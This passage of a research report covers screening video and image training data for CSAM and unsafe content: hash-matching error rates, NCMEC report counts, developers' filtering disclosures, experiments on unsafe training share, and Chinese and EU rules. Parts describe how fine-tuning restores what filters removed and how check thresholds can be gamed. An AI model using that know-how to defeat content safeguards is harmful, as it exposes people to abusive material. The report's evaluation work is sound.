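The precision was therefore 0.40%, or about 250 false alarms for every confirmed item. Yet the false positive rate must have been low, because Amazon scanned billions of items. If the total was two billion, the scan wrongly flagged only about one harmless item in 1,800. Precision was still low because CSAM was so rare among the scanned items.

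Amazon's result suggests that most hash matches can be wrong when the matching limit is loose. PixelProse's builders dismissed 92 PhotoDNA matches as probable false positives, but nobody can tell how likely that is without knowing the limit they used.

#### Removing and reporting

A loose threshold makes sense for deleting training data, because losing a million harmless items out of billions makes almost no difference to a model. Reporting the same items to NCMEC does much more harm. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, none of Amazon's reports was actionable because they included no location or suspect information. NCMEC also said that the reports contained neither the file nor its hash, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*.

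Amazon now has people confirm detections in public web data before it reports them, and its reports include the source address and file name, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. NCMEC told the committee in August 2026 that Amazon and the seven other companies under investigation had significantly improved their reports.

These figures don't measure recall. The loose limit suggests Amazon caught most altered copies of known pictures, but the scan wasn't designed to find new ones. Amazon has since added filters to reduce false positives. These filters may also discard some real matches, and Amazon hasn't published a test of that. The 4,376 figure also depends on Amazon's own review.

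#### How a statistic grew

NCMEC's reporting form had a single checkbox for "Generative AI", and Amazon's reports were counted under it. In July 2025, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in half a year and presented them as a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Pfefferkorn points out that 380,000 of those reports came from Amazon and that none of the Amazon reports concerned AI-generated material.

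NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts more than 1.5 million AI-related reports for all of 2025, including 1.1 million from Amazon and at least 12,000 about CSAM in other companies' training data. But in January an NCMEC official had told Bloomberg that the other companies had made only "a handful" of such reports. NCMEC hasn't explained the difference or said how many of the 12,000 have been confirmed. Given Amazon's experience, it would be unwise to treat them all as real finds.

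Other companies have disclosed less. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had found and reported possible CSAM in their training data. Meta and Anthropic also search for it. Anthropic had reported none from its training data, and Meta wouldn't comment on whether it had found any.

### From images to video

No one appears to have published an audit of this kind for a web-scraped video dataset. Amazon's scan covered images and videos, but the company doesn't state how many of the 4,376 confirmed items were videos. The rates for LAION-5B can't be used to estimate the rate in a video dataset like LAION-BVD, because LAION-5B's images came from all over the web, while nearly all of LAION-BVD's videos had to get past YouTube's moderation.

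Hash matching can work for video. NCMEC uses it to recognize videos it has seen before, and repeats are common. Of the 26.3 million videos that companies reported in 2025, only 28% were unique, compared with 48% of the images. Companies' use of hash matching may partly explain these shares, since it finds the same known files repeatedly.

However, exact hashes are of little use to someone who downloads from YouTube. The site converts uploaded videos to its own formats, so the downloaded file differs from the one whose hash is on the list, even if the two look identical. Cutting the video into clips creates more new files with different hashes.

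Builders therefore need perceptual hashes of individual frames. At one frame per second, LAION-BVD has 48.6 billion frames, more than eight times the number of images in LAION-5B. With that many frames, the simple 64-bit example with a limit of four differing bits would produce about 18,000 false matches instead of 370. Black frames and common title cards would add many more, because they look the same in thousands of unrelated videos.

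A builder can reduce these errors by requiring several consecutive frames to match one known video in the same order, which unrelated videos will rarely do by accident. But the rule could miss a two- or three-second scene inserted into a long cartoon, or a sped-up copy. Cropping, mirroring or adding a wide border can also change a frame's fingerprint so much that it no longer matches.

Builders should also keep the fingerprints. LAION was able to clean its image dataset in 2024 only because it had computed the hashes the year before. A 64-bit fingerprint for every second of LAION-BVD would take up about 390 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. LAION could then ask a partner such as C3P to check the fingerprints against each new version of the partner's list. LAION could remove matching videos without anyone opening them.

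## Video generators: what filtered and unfiltered training data do to the model

Screening matters most for models that generate video, because they can turn what they have learned into new scenes, whereas ViCLIP can only match videos with text. Many generators, including OpenAI's Sora, are diffusion models. During training, the developer adds random noise to a clip, and the model learns to remove the noise using the caption as a guide. To make a new video, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

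### Copying and combining

Sometimes the result closely resembles a training clip. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, looked for videos that occur repeatedly in WebVid-10M and gave 500 of their captions to generators trained on that dataset. They scored each generated video by its most similar pair of frames:

score = max *s*(*G*ᵢ, *T*ⱼ)

Here *G*ᵢ is a frame of the generated video, *T*ⱼ is a frame of the training video, and *s* is the similarity between the two frames, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers counted any score above 0.4 as copying, so one copied frame was enough. They also compared movement, because a person's walk can identify them.

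| Model | Videos with a copied frame | Videos with copied movement |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 18.0% | 33.1% |
| LaVie | 20.2% | 25.3% |
| VideoCrafter1 | 3.8% | 19.3% |
| VideoCrafter2 | 3.9% | 22.7% |

The team chose the captions most likely to cause copying, so ordinary users would see much less of it. Repetition in the training data is a major cause of copying, so an unsafe clip that appears many times is a bigger problem than one that appears once.

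ModelScope also reproduced still images. When it was prompted with captions known to trigger copying, 15.4% of its videos contained a close match to a picture from LAION's image data. ModelScope builds on the image generator Stable Diffusion, which was trained on those pictures. A developer who carefully screens every video can therefore still inherit unsafe material from an image model.

Generators can also combine things they learned separately. A model trained on cats and violins can show a cat playing the violin, and it can likewise make an unsafe scene from harmless parts, so removing every illegal file is not enough to prevent illegal output. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that child-safety organizations advise developers to remove pictures of children from any dataset that includes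 adult sexual content.

### What developers disclose about their training videos

OpenAI trained Sora on public datasets, web crawls, licensed collections and its own material. According to the *Sora System Card* (2024), before training, OpenAI removed "the most explicit, violent, or otherwise sensitive content", such as some hate symbols, by extending the methods from its image generators DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. The word "most" implies that milder material stayed in, but OpenAI doesn't disclose the threshold. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) is even less specific, referring to "rigorous filtering" and safety classifiers.

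Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) says that Google removed unsafe captions from Veo's training data and filtered the videos for "compliance and safety metrics". It doesn't name those metrics or say whether Google discarded a clip when it removed the clip's caption. Google's Gemini models helped write the captions, and the caption check could catch a violent clip only if a caption mentioned the violence.

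Google has added little detail since. Google DeepMind's *Veo 2 Model Card* has nearly the same wording. For Veo 3.1 Lite, released in April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the Veo 3 card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), published in May, covers the filtering in one sentence and no longer mentions unsafe captions.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the technical reports of ten popular open-weight video generators, which anyone can download. Alibaba's report on Wan has one sentence on NSFW filtering, and the review found no mention of it in the reports on Tencent's HunyuanVideo or Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion. That doesn't prove that these companies did no filtering, especially since the review covered only English documents. Kamachee and colleagues also wrote to all ten developers. Only the CogVideoX team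 replied, and it said it had filtered NSFW data but didn't explain how.

| Model | Material removed | Method | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | The most explicit, violent or sensitive content | Extension of the DALL·E filters | Not disclosed |
| Sora 2 | Harmful or sensitive content | Safety classifiers | Not disclosed |
| Veo 2 and 3 | Unsafe captions; videos that fail unnamed safety metrics | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
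| Gemini Omni Flash | Videos that fail unnamed safety metrics | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Wan 2.1 | "Inappropriate content" | NSFW scores for all training data | Not disclosed |
| HunyuanVideo | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Stable Video Diffusion | No mention | No mention | No mention |

The report on Motif-Video, the 2026 generator whose pipeline tags and discards NSFW clips, gives more detail about the method. But none of these developers has published what share of the targeted content its filter catches or how much of its training data that content still makes up.

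OpenAI does publish such figures for the filters that check Sora's output. In a test with about 200 attempts to obtain nudity or suggestive content, the original Sora's safeguards stopped 97.6%. For Sora 2, OpenAI ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, then measured how much of the unsafe output its safeguards blocked. The share ranged from 95.1% for violence and gore to 99.7% for self-harm. The model still produced unsafe scenes in this test, so filtering the training data had not removed its ability to do so.

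### Stable Diffusion with and without a filter

The best real-world comparison is between three generations of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. The company trained the 1.x versions on lightly filtered LAION data, which included some of the illegal images that Thiel later found. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, it removed adult content with LAION's NSFW classifier, and users complained. Kamachee and colleagues believe that Stability AI resumed training on NSFW content for the next generation, SDXL, released in July 2023, but the company's report on SDXL doesn't describe the NSFW content in the training data.

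Kamachee and colleagues then searched Civitai, a website where people share images and fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, often to specialize it. The last two rows of the table are based on their figures.

| | 1.x | 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content filtered from training data | Little | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Image results for three NSFW search terms | More than 179,000 | 128 | More than 300,000 |
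| Fine-tuned models tagged NSFW | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| NSFW models per harmless model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Harmless models | About 75,700 | About 930 | About 27,600 |
| NSFW share of all fine-tuned models | 33% | 17% | 41% |

The drop from 37,075 NSFW models to 186 overstates the filter's effect, because people made few models of any kind with version 2.x. The number of harmless models also fell, to about an eightieth of its earlier level. The NSFW share is a better measure, and it fell by only about half. The filter may still have contributed to the general decline, since one user wrote that people had abandoned version 2.0 because it couldn't produce NSFW content.

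Kamachee and colleagues call the link between filtering and lower NSFW use an association because the versions differed in other ways too. They mention changes to the model's design and users' preferences as possible causes. One design change was a new text encoder, which converts a prompt into numbers. Users also complained that version 2.0 was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles, which would make it less attractive for many purposes.

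A text encoder can have a large effect on how often a generator produces unsafe images. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich and colleagues trained an image generator on data without any flagged images, and 16.6% of its test images were unsafe. With a text encoder designed to suppress unsafe meanings, the figure was 9.6%. Stability AI didn't use that encoder, but the result illustrates why comparing versions can't isolate the effect of the training data.

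### Open video models

Kamachee and colleagues also studied which open-weight video models people use for NSFW material. They searched for ten model families on Civitai, in an archive of Civitai's models, and in three general and three NSFW Reddit forums. They then divided each family's share of the NSFW results by its share of the harmless ones. Wan, for example, accounted for 40.1% of the results in the NSFW forums and 15.8% in the general ones, a ratio of 2.54.

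| Model | Reddit results | Models on Civitai and archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

They conclude that people use all four disproportionately for NSFW content. The evidence is consistent only for Wan. HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video each have a ratio above 1 on just one of three measures. The searches count mentions and uploads, and an NSFW video isn't necessarily abusive, so the figures are at best a rough guide to how many videos were made without the consent of the people in them.

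Alibaba reports that it filtered Wan's training data, but Kamachee and colleagues infer that the filter was not a strong safeguard. It may have missed a lot of harmful content, or users may have added the ability to generate such content through fine-tuning. Without a recall figure from Alibaba, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Wan was also popular, accounting for 91% of the harmless videos in the Civitai comparison.

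### 937 unsafe videos

*Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation*, a paper by Pang, Xiong and colleagues at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, tested the open generator MagicTime with prompts from the forum 4chan and the prompt-sharing site Lexica. The researchers discarded duplicates and failed videos, leaving 2,112 of 5,607. They recruited 600 people online to judge the videos, of whom 403 passed an attention check. Each person watched 30 videos, so the average video had nearly six ratings.

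The raters' labels led to 937 unsafe videos, or 44% of the total. A video could belong to several categories:

- distorted or weird (590);
- terrifying (579);
- pornographic (445);
- violent or bloody (204);
- political (39).

The 44% figure is not the rate for ordinary use, because most of the prompts came from collections of unsafe prompts. The two largest categories are also very broad and include distorted or frightening videos that many dataset builders would keep. The counts for pornography and violence are more relevant here, and show that a freely available model could produce both.

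The researchers labelled the output of two more generators themselves. They counted 391 pornographic videos from AnimateDiff, which builds on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 353 from VideoCrafter, which builds on version 2.1, the one trained on filtered images. If both generators received the same prompts, VideoCrafter produced only about 10% fewer. This isn't a clean test of the filter either, because VideoCrafter also trained on videos that may have contained sexual material. But it suggests that filtering the image generator's training data may not be enough to keep a video generator from producing pornography.

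### How many missed examples are enough

Friedrich and colleagues ran a controlled experiment that changed only the amount of unsafe material in the training data. They used the 7.94 million computer-generated images mentioned earlier, of which one classifier had marked 1.2% as unsafe. They trained the same image generator on seven versions of the data, then tested each model with 9,000 prompts designed to produce unsafe images and 1,000 harmless prompts.

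| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

Raising the share of unsafe images in the training data from zero to 1.2% increased unsafe output by about four percentage points, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. A small share of unsafe material therefore causes much of the increase, and a filter that cuts the share from 10% to 5% may barely reduce unsafe output. With harmless prompts, about 1% of the output was unsafe whatever the training data, so most users would never notice the difference.

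Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the share of unsafe images matters more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output from the model trained on the large dataset and 26.2% from the one trained on the small dataset. However, every model trained for the same number of steps and processed 25.6 million images, counting repeats, so the small-dataset model processed each unsafe image about 26 times, compared with three times for the large-dataset model. To check whether this repetition explained the result, the team trained a model on data with 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long. Its unsafe output barely changed, from 18.4% to 18.8%, whereas doubling the share added 1.6 points. This supports their conclusion, although they tested the effect of repetition only at a low share.

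If the share of unsafe videos in the training data is what matters, the residual rate, meaning the share left after filtering, is the most useful figure a dataset builder could publish. In the example at the start of this report, a filter with 90% recall cut that share from 1% to 0.10%. If the effect is roughly proportional below 1.2%, unsafe output would fall from about 3.3 percentage points above the clean-data level to about 0.3.

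Even after Friedrich and colleagues removed every training image that any of four classifiers had flagged, 13.6% of the model's output was unsafe. When the filtered training data consisted of real photographs from the web instead of computer-generated images, the figure was 23.1%. They attribute much of this to the model's ability to combine harmless things into unsafe images.

#### Some categories need examples more than others

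Nudity and sexual content in the output rose most consistently with the amount of unsafe training data. Hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship, perhaps because they depend more on context than on visual details. At the 1.2% level, weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images but accounted for only 0.8 of the four added points. Nudity made up 27.9% of those images and accounted for 1.8 points. A builder with a limited budget may therefore gain more from a better nudity filter than from a better weapons filter, even if weapons are more common.

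#### A few hundred pictures of one person

A model needs far fewer examples to learn a particular face or style. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) defines an "imitation threshold" as the smallest number of training images of a concept that lets a model produce it recognizably. The ideal way to measure this threshold would be to train many models with different numbers of images, but the paper estimates that this could cost $10 million for a single concept.

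They instead studied finished versions of Stable Diffusion. For hundreds of celebrities, politicians and art styles, they estimated how many training images of each the model had seen. They had to check the pictures because only about 60% of the images whose captions mentioned a concept showed it. They then generated 1,000 images per concept, sorted the concepts by number of training images, and looked for the point where the imitations became much better, which was between 200 and 600 training images, depending on the model and the subject.

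Six hundred images are about one in four million of the 2.3 billion in one of the training datasets, so a dataset could have a very low residual rate and still contain enough pictures for a model to learn someone's face. The estimate doesn't mean that 199 pornographic images are harmless, because the models had already learned what faces look like from millions of other pictures and only had to learn one more. The method also assumes that every picture of a concept contributes equally to learning it and that nothing besides the number of pictures explains why well-known people are easier to imitate.

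#### A filter that missed 6%

Creţu and colleagues tested what a realistic filter misses by trying to remove all children from two image datasets, using more than 20 detection methods. The best method found 93.9% of the pictures with children in a test sample, but it also flagged 35% of those without. They estimate that at least 9,800 pictures of children remained in the smaller dataset, which had 2.3 million images.

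They then trained image generators on the filtered and unfiltered data. To avoid making anything illegal or harmful, they tested whether the models could show a child wearing glasses, and people judged the results. If one attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

The filter lowered *r*, but the models still needed no more than 12 attempts for a 95% chance of success. The children they generated also looked about seven years older than those from the unfiltered models. The filter had changed what the models learned, but the remaining pictures were enough for the models to learn the concept.

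#### From images to video

All three studies used images, and a similar experiment on video would cost much more. Their results probably apply best to things visible in a single frame, such as nudity, a face or a wound. Many open video generators from 2023 and 2024 started as image generators. According to Pang and colleagues, developers usually left the layers that handle the picture unchanged and trained new ones for movement. The video model could then try to animate anything the image model could draw.

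The numbers from image experiments are less likely to carry over to video. An 11-second clip at 25 frames a second contains 275 pictures, but they are nearly identical, so the model surely learns less from them than from 275 separate photos. Violence may also depend on movement, which is absent from an image model's training data. A video generator might need many examples of a punch even if it can already depict two people fighting. Sora 2 and Veo 3 also generate speech, and an experiment on images can't show how many hateful speeches a model must be trained on before it can imitate one.

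### What else a filter removes

Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of image quality from filtering. However, the usual quality scores are averages over thousands of images, so a model can lose the ability to depict a particular subject without the score changing much. Creţu and colleagues found few significant changes in such a score after they removed images of children from the training data, but they found several side effects when they looked at three related subjects.

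Filtering the larger dataset, of pictures with faces, made it harder to generate a playground, presumably because most playground pictures included children. When asked for a mother, the models trained on filtered data showed older women. The model trained on the larger dataset also produced more paintings and fewer realistic photos of women. A filter with fewer false positives fixed two of these problems but caused new ones with the other dataset, so better precision isn't a complete solution.

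In 2022, OpenAI reported that filtering sexual and violent images out of DALL·E 2's training data had made the model show fewer women. OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight to compensate. A classifier that makes more mistakes on some groups than others could similarly make a model show fewer people from minorities. Google reports that Veo 3 tends to show people with lighter skin when the prompt doesn't specify race, but it doesn't say whether its filters contributed.

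A filter for blood and nudity will also remove medical footage, such as operations, births and breast examinations, even if it works as intended. A generator trained on the filtered data may then produce inaccurate teaching videos for a nursing school. If the developer keeps the footage, the model will learn what open wounds look like.

### Fine-tuning after filtering

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on the material that the developer removed. Creţu and colleagues found that fine-tuning their filtered models on pictures of children almost eliminated the filter's protection. Their filter had missed some pictures of children, so they also simulated a perfect filter using Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and so was absent from its training data. The model couldn't generate the character from its name or from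 20 descriptions. After the model was fine-tuned on 200 pictures, 87 of 100 generated images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses.

They conclude that filtering offers no protection for open-weight models and limited protection for closed ones, whose users normally can't change them. Kamachee and colleagues agree that fine-tuning can restore what a filter removed, but argue that having to do so discourages people with little skill or patience, including the many teenagers who make sexual deepfakes. The two views are compatible if the aim is to reduce the number of abusive videos, but one skilled person can share a fine-tuned model with everyone else.

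Developers can also train a finished model to resist fine-tuning that would restore unwanted content. Kamachee and colleagues cite a method that kept image generators from relearning NSFW content for up to 2,500 fine-tuning steps but still let them learn harmless images. Most such methods are easier to defeat, and the research has focused on image models.

Even fine-tuning on safe images can weaken the effect of a filter. Developers often fine-tune a model on attractive images to improve its style. When Friedrich and colleagues did this with a small set of images that all four classifiers had labeled safe, unsafe output from their cleanest model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. It remained safer than the model trained on 9.6% unsafe data, but the gap shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points. A developer who tests a model only before this step could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

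### Detectors need the removed material

A detector has to learn from the same material that a developer wants to keep out of a generator. Pang and colleagues used their unsafe videos to train classifiers that inspect a video while the generator is still making it, so that the software can stop early. After 20 of the 50 steps, the best settings were 99% accurate for MagicTime and between 91% and 92% accurate for the other two generators. When the classifiers had only the first few steps, they did worst on political videos. The researchers attribute this to the small number of examples, since MagicTime had produced only 39.

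Developers can resolve this conflict by removing the material from the generator's training data and keeping it in a separate, restricted collection. They can't keep such a collection of CSAM. OpenAI instead checks the pictures and videos people upload to Sora with tools from the child-safety organization Thorn. One tool compares uploads with known CSAM, and a classifier screens for new material.

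## China's sampling rule and other legal duties to screen training data

Alibaba's report on Wan covers filtering in one sentence, without figures. Yet in China, where Alibaba is based, official rules for generative AI set numerical limits on how much harmful material a company's training data may contain.

The limits appear in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). TC260 is China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. A company that registers a generative AI service with the authorities should assess it against this document and submit a report. A national standard based on it, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025 under the number GB/T 45654-2025. Alibaba helped draft both documents. They contain three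 checks:

| Check | Amount checked | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | A sample of no fixed size | No more than 5% illegal or harmful content |
| Manual check of the training data | At least 4,000 random items | At least 96% must pass |
| Automated check of the training data | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% must pass |

Companies also have to filter all their training data, so the limits determine how much harmful material the filter may miss and don't allow companies to keep harmful items they have found.

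In 2024, TC260 listed all three checks as requirements. The 2025 standard keeps the 5% limit as a requirement but moves the other two checks to an appendix of reference methods. The "GB/T" in its name also means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, although the authorities can still use it when they review a service.

The 2024 document lets a company do the assessment itself or hire someone else. If the company does its own assessment, at least three responsible people, including its legal representative, must sign the report. The 2025 standard requires companies to tell users about things like a service's limitations, but not about these pass rates. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, translated the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard. It says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

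### Which harms count

Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "socialist core values" (eight risks);
- discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender or age (nine);
- commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property (five);
- violations of other people's rights, such as using someone's likeness without permission (seven);
- inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services such as medical information (two).

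The first group includes the promotion of violence, obscenity and pornography, as well as political offences such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and encouraging separatism. The introduction to CSET's translation of a draft companion standard, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, explains that "safety" in the standard includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. An interview with a Chinese dissident could therefore fail the check even if it contains nothing violent or sexual.

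The 5% limit covers the first 29 risks, and the 2024 pass rates cover all 31. No individual risk has its own limit, so if 3% of a company's videos fail, that 3% could be all pornography or contain none. CSAM is not listed separately and would come under pornography or under content that other laws prohibit. One such video would count as a single failure, the same as a video that infringes copyright.

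Taken literally, the list would also rule out much of what people scrape from YouTube. Few people who appear in the videos have agreed to let an AI company use their likeness, and many videos contain somebody else's music or film clips. A company that counted all of these as failures would be unlikely to reach 96%. Companies presumably read these entries more narrowly, but neither document explains how to interpret them.

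War reporting is another unclear case. The list refers to the "promotion" of violence, which suggests that a news report from a battlefield could be allowed. The company has to decide this itself, because the 2024 document only requires it to write labelling rules for all 31 risks.

### How the rule applies to video

Under the 2024 document, a company checks a sample of 4,000 items from its whole training collection. If 99% of the items are texts and 1% are videos, the sample will contain about 40 videos. If every video failed and every text passed, the collection would still pass, with a rate of about 99%. The 2025 standard prevents this by setting the sample at 4,000 items of each type, so a company that trains on video has to check 4,000 videos.

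The rule doesn't define an item, however. If an item is a whole video of average LAION-BVD length (about ten minutes), one person would need 673 hours, or four working months, to watch the sample. If an item is an 11-second clip, watching it would take 12 hours. The definition can also determine whether a collection passes. If each video has 23 clips and one video in ten contains a single unsafe clip, the collection would fail when items are whole videos, because 10% of them are unsafe, but pass easily when items are clips, because only 0.4% of them are.

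The definition of a source is just as important. According to the State Administration for Market Regulation, a source can be a domain name, a data provider or an open-source dataset. All of YouTube could count as one source, and a channel that shows nothing but beatings would barely change the average. YT-Temporal-1B was screened channel by channel, which is much stricter in this respect, although only titles were checked.

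When a Chinese company trains on videos from a public list of links, the videos count as data it collected itself, so these duties still apply. The company must have collection records and leave out anything whose owner has forbidden collection, for example through a robots.txt file, which lists what automated programs may not copy. It must also use more than one source of video and combine foreign and domestic material.

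TC260 also prohibited training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws. China blocks YouTube, so this prohibition could have excluded the whole site. The 2025 standard's rules on data sources don't include the prohibition.

### What 4,000 items can show

Let *p* be the true share of items that would fail. With a limit of 96%, a sample of 4,000 passes if it contains no more than 160 failures. The probability of that is

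P(pass) = Σ C(4000, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, added up for *k* from 0 to 160.

Here C(4000, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of 4,000. The table gives the result for several values of *p*.

| True share that would fail | Expected failures in the sample | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | Practically 100% |
| 3% | 120 | Over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 140 | 96% |
| 4% | 160 | 52% |
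| 4.5% | 180 | 7% |
| 5% | 200 | 0.2% |

The sample is large enough to enforce the limit, because a collection with 5% harmful items will almost certainly fail. But the limit is lenient. A collection with 1% harmful items would produce about 40 failures in the sample, a quarter of the number allowed. A collection of 80 million videos could contain 2.8 million harmful ones (3.5%) and still have a 96% chance of passing.

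The share of unsafe material that China's limit allows can affect a model. In the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, an image generator's unsafe output rose fastest while the share of unsafe training images was within that limit. The comparison is rough, because the Chinese rule also counts separatism and copyright infringement, which their classifiers didn't look for.

The number of failures is more informative than the pass-or-fail result. If reviewers find 40 failures in a sample of 4,000, the true share is probably between 0.7% and 1.4% (at the 95% confidence level). A company that records those failures and sorts them by type of harm has a useful estimate of the share of harmful content left in its data.

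#### When reviewers find nothing

Suppose the reviewers find no unsafe items at all. If the true share is *p*, the chance of drawing *n* safe items in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The next table applies the rule to a collection of 80 million videos averaging 606 seconds.

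| Videos checked, none unsafe | Upper bound on the unsafe share | Unsafe videos there could still be | Hours to watch the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2.4 million | 17 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 240,000 | 168 |
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 60,000 | 673 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 8,000 | 5,050 |

The third column is an upper limit, so the true number could be zero. A sample of 4,000 gives the same limit on the share whether the collection has 800,000 videos or 80 million, but that share of the larger collection is 100 times as many videos.

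The sample also has to be random. If someone checks the first 4,000 files in a folder, and they all come from a few cooking channels, the rule of three doesn't apply to the remaining files.

It also assumes that reviewers recognize every unsafe video, which is doubtful given how often the trained reviewers in *MetaHarm* disagreed. If they recognize only a share *r*, the bound becomes 3/(*rn*). If *r* is 80%, a sample of 4,000 videos in which reviewers find nothing unsafe is consistent with up to 75,000 unsafe videos in the dataset, instead of 60,000.

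#### Looking where the classifier is suspicious

Reviewers waste most of their time on harmless videos when they check a random sample. If a classifier has already scored the collection for unsafe content, they can check more of the high-scoring videos. The following example uses an invented collection of 10 million videos, 69,000 of them unsafe.

| Classifier score | Videos | Unsafe share | Unsafe videos |
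|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200,000 | 20% | 40,000 |
| Middle | 800,000 | 2.5% | 20,000 |
| Low | 9,000,000 | 0.1% | 9,000 |

To estimate the total from such a sample, the builder multiplies each group's unsafe share in the sample by the number of videos in that group and adds the results:

estimate = *N*₁*p*₁ + *N*₂*p*₂ + *N*₃*p*₃

Here *N*₁ is the number of videos in the high-scoring group and *p*₁ is the unsafe share that reviewers found there. The builder can divide the same 4,000 checks among the groups in different ways:

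| Checks in the high, middle and low groups | Unsafe videos found, on average | Margin of error for the total of 69,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 320 and 3,600 (about what a random sample gives) | 28 | ± 26,000 |
| 650, 1,020 and 2,330 | 158 | ± 15,000 |
| 2,000, 1,000 and 1,000 | 426 | ± 20,000 |
| 4,000, none and none | 800 | No estimate |

The third division finds 15 times as many unsafe videos as a random sample for the same effort, so it suits a builder who wants examples to remove or to train a better classifier on. The second division finds fewer but is better for estimating the total, because a small error in the huge low-scoring group matters more than a large error in the small group. The last division finds the most unsafe videos but gives the builder no information about the videos the classifier labels safe.

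The low-scoring group is still a weak point in the third division. Its 1,000 checks will often find nothing unsafe, and by the rule of three, the group could then still contain as many as 27,000 unsafe videos.

A Chinese company can use this method in addition to the official check. It can't simply report that 89% of the 4,000 videos in the third division passed, because those videos aren't a random sample of its data.

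### The automated check

The automated check covers far more material. For 55 million clips, a tenth is 5.5 million, which the fast stage of SafeLens could process in about two and a half days on one chip, not counting the time to load the clips. With so many items, chance hardly affects the result, but the classifier's mistakes do. The share of items it flags is

flagged share = *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate.

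If 4% of the clips are unsafe and a classifier with no false positives finds half of them, it flags 2% and the data passes. If none of the clips are unsafe but the classifier wrongly flags 9.5% of them, as SafeLens did with safe clips in one test, the data fails. A company can change the result by moving the classifier's threshold, without removing any clips.

Neither document includes an instruction to run the automated check with a different classifier from the one used for filtering. If a company removes everything its classifier flags, then runs the same classifier at the same threshold on the remaining clips, the pass rate will be 100% no matter how many unsafe clips the classifier missed. Of the two checks, only the manual one can reveal those misses.

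The other tool for this check is a keyword list, which the company should update weekly. The list should have at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each of the eight risks in the "socialist core values" group. For video, a keyword search works only on titles, captions and transcripts.

### Europe: describing the measures

The European Union sets no pass rate for training data, but its AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, to publish a summary of their training content. This duty began on August 2, 2025. Companies whose models were on the EU market before that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty also applies to free and open-source models.

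Companies have to use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). In one section, they must describe in general terms what they did to avoid or remove content that is illegal under EU law. The form mentions blacklists, keywords and classifiers as example methods, and CSAM and terrorist content as material to look for. Companies don't have to give details of their internal practices.

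An answer such as "We used keywords and a classifier" might therefore be enough, even though readers couldn't tell from it whether the filter catches 5% or 95% of illegal videos. The form also describes such measures only as "advisable" when the data is likely to include illegal content. The question doesn't cover lawful pornography or gore.

The rest of the form may be more useful for judging video screening. Most companies must list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content taken, though small companies have a lighter rule. Companies must also name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of their public data of one type. If a company trained largely on LAION-BVD, readers could look up how LAION screened it.

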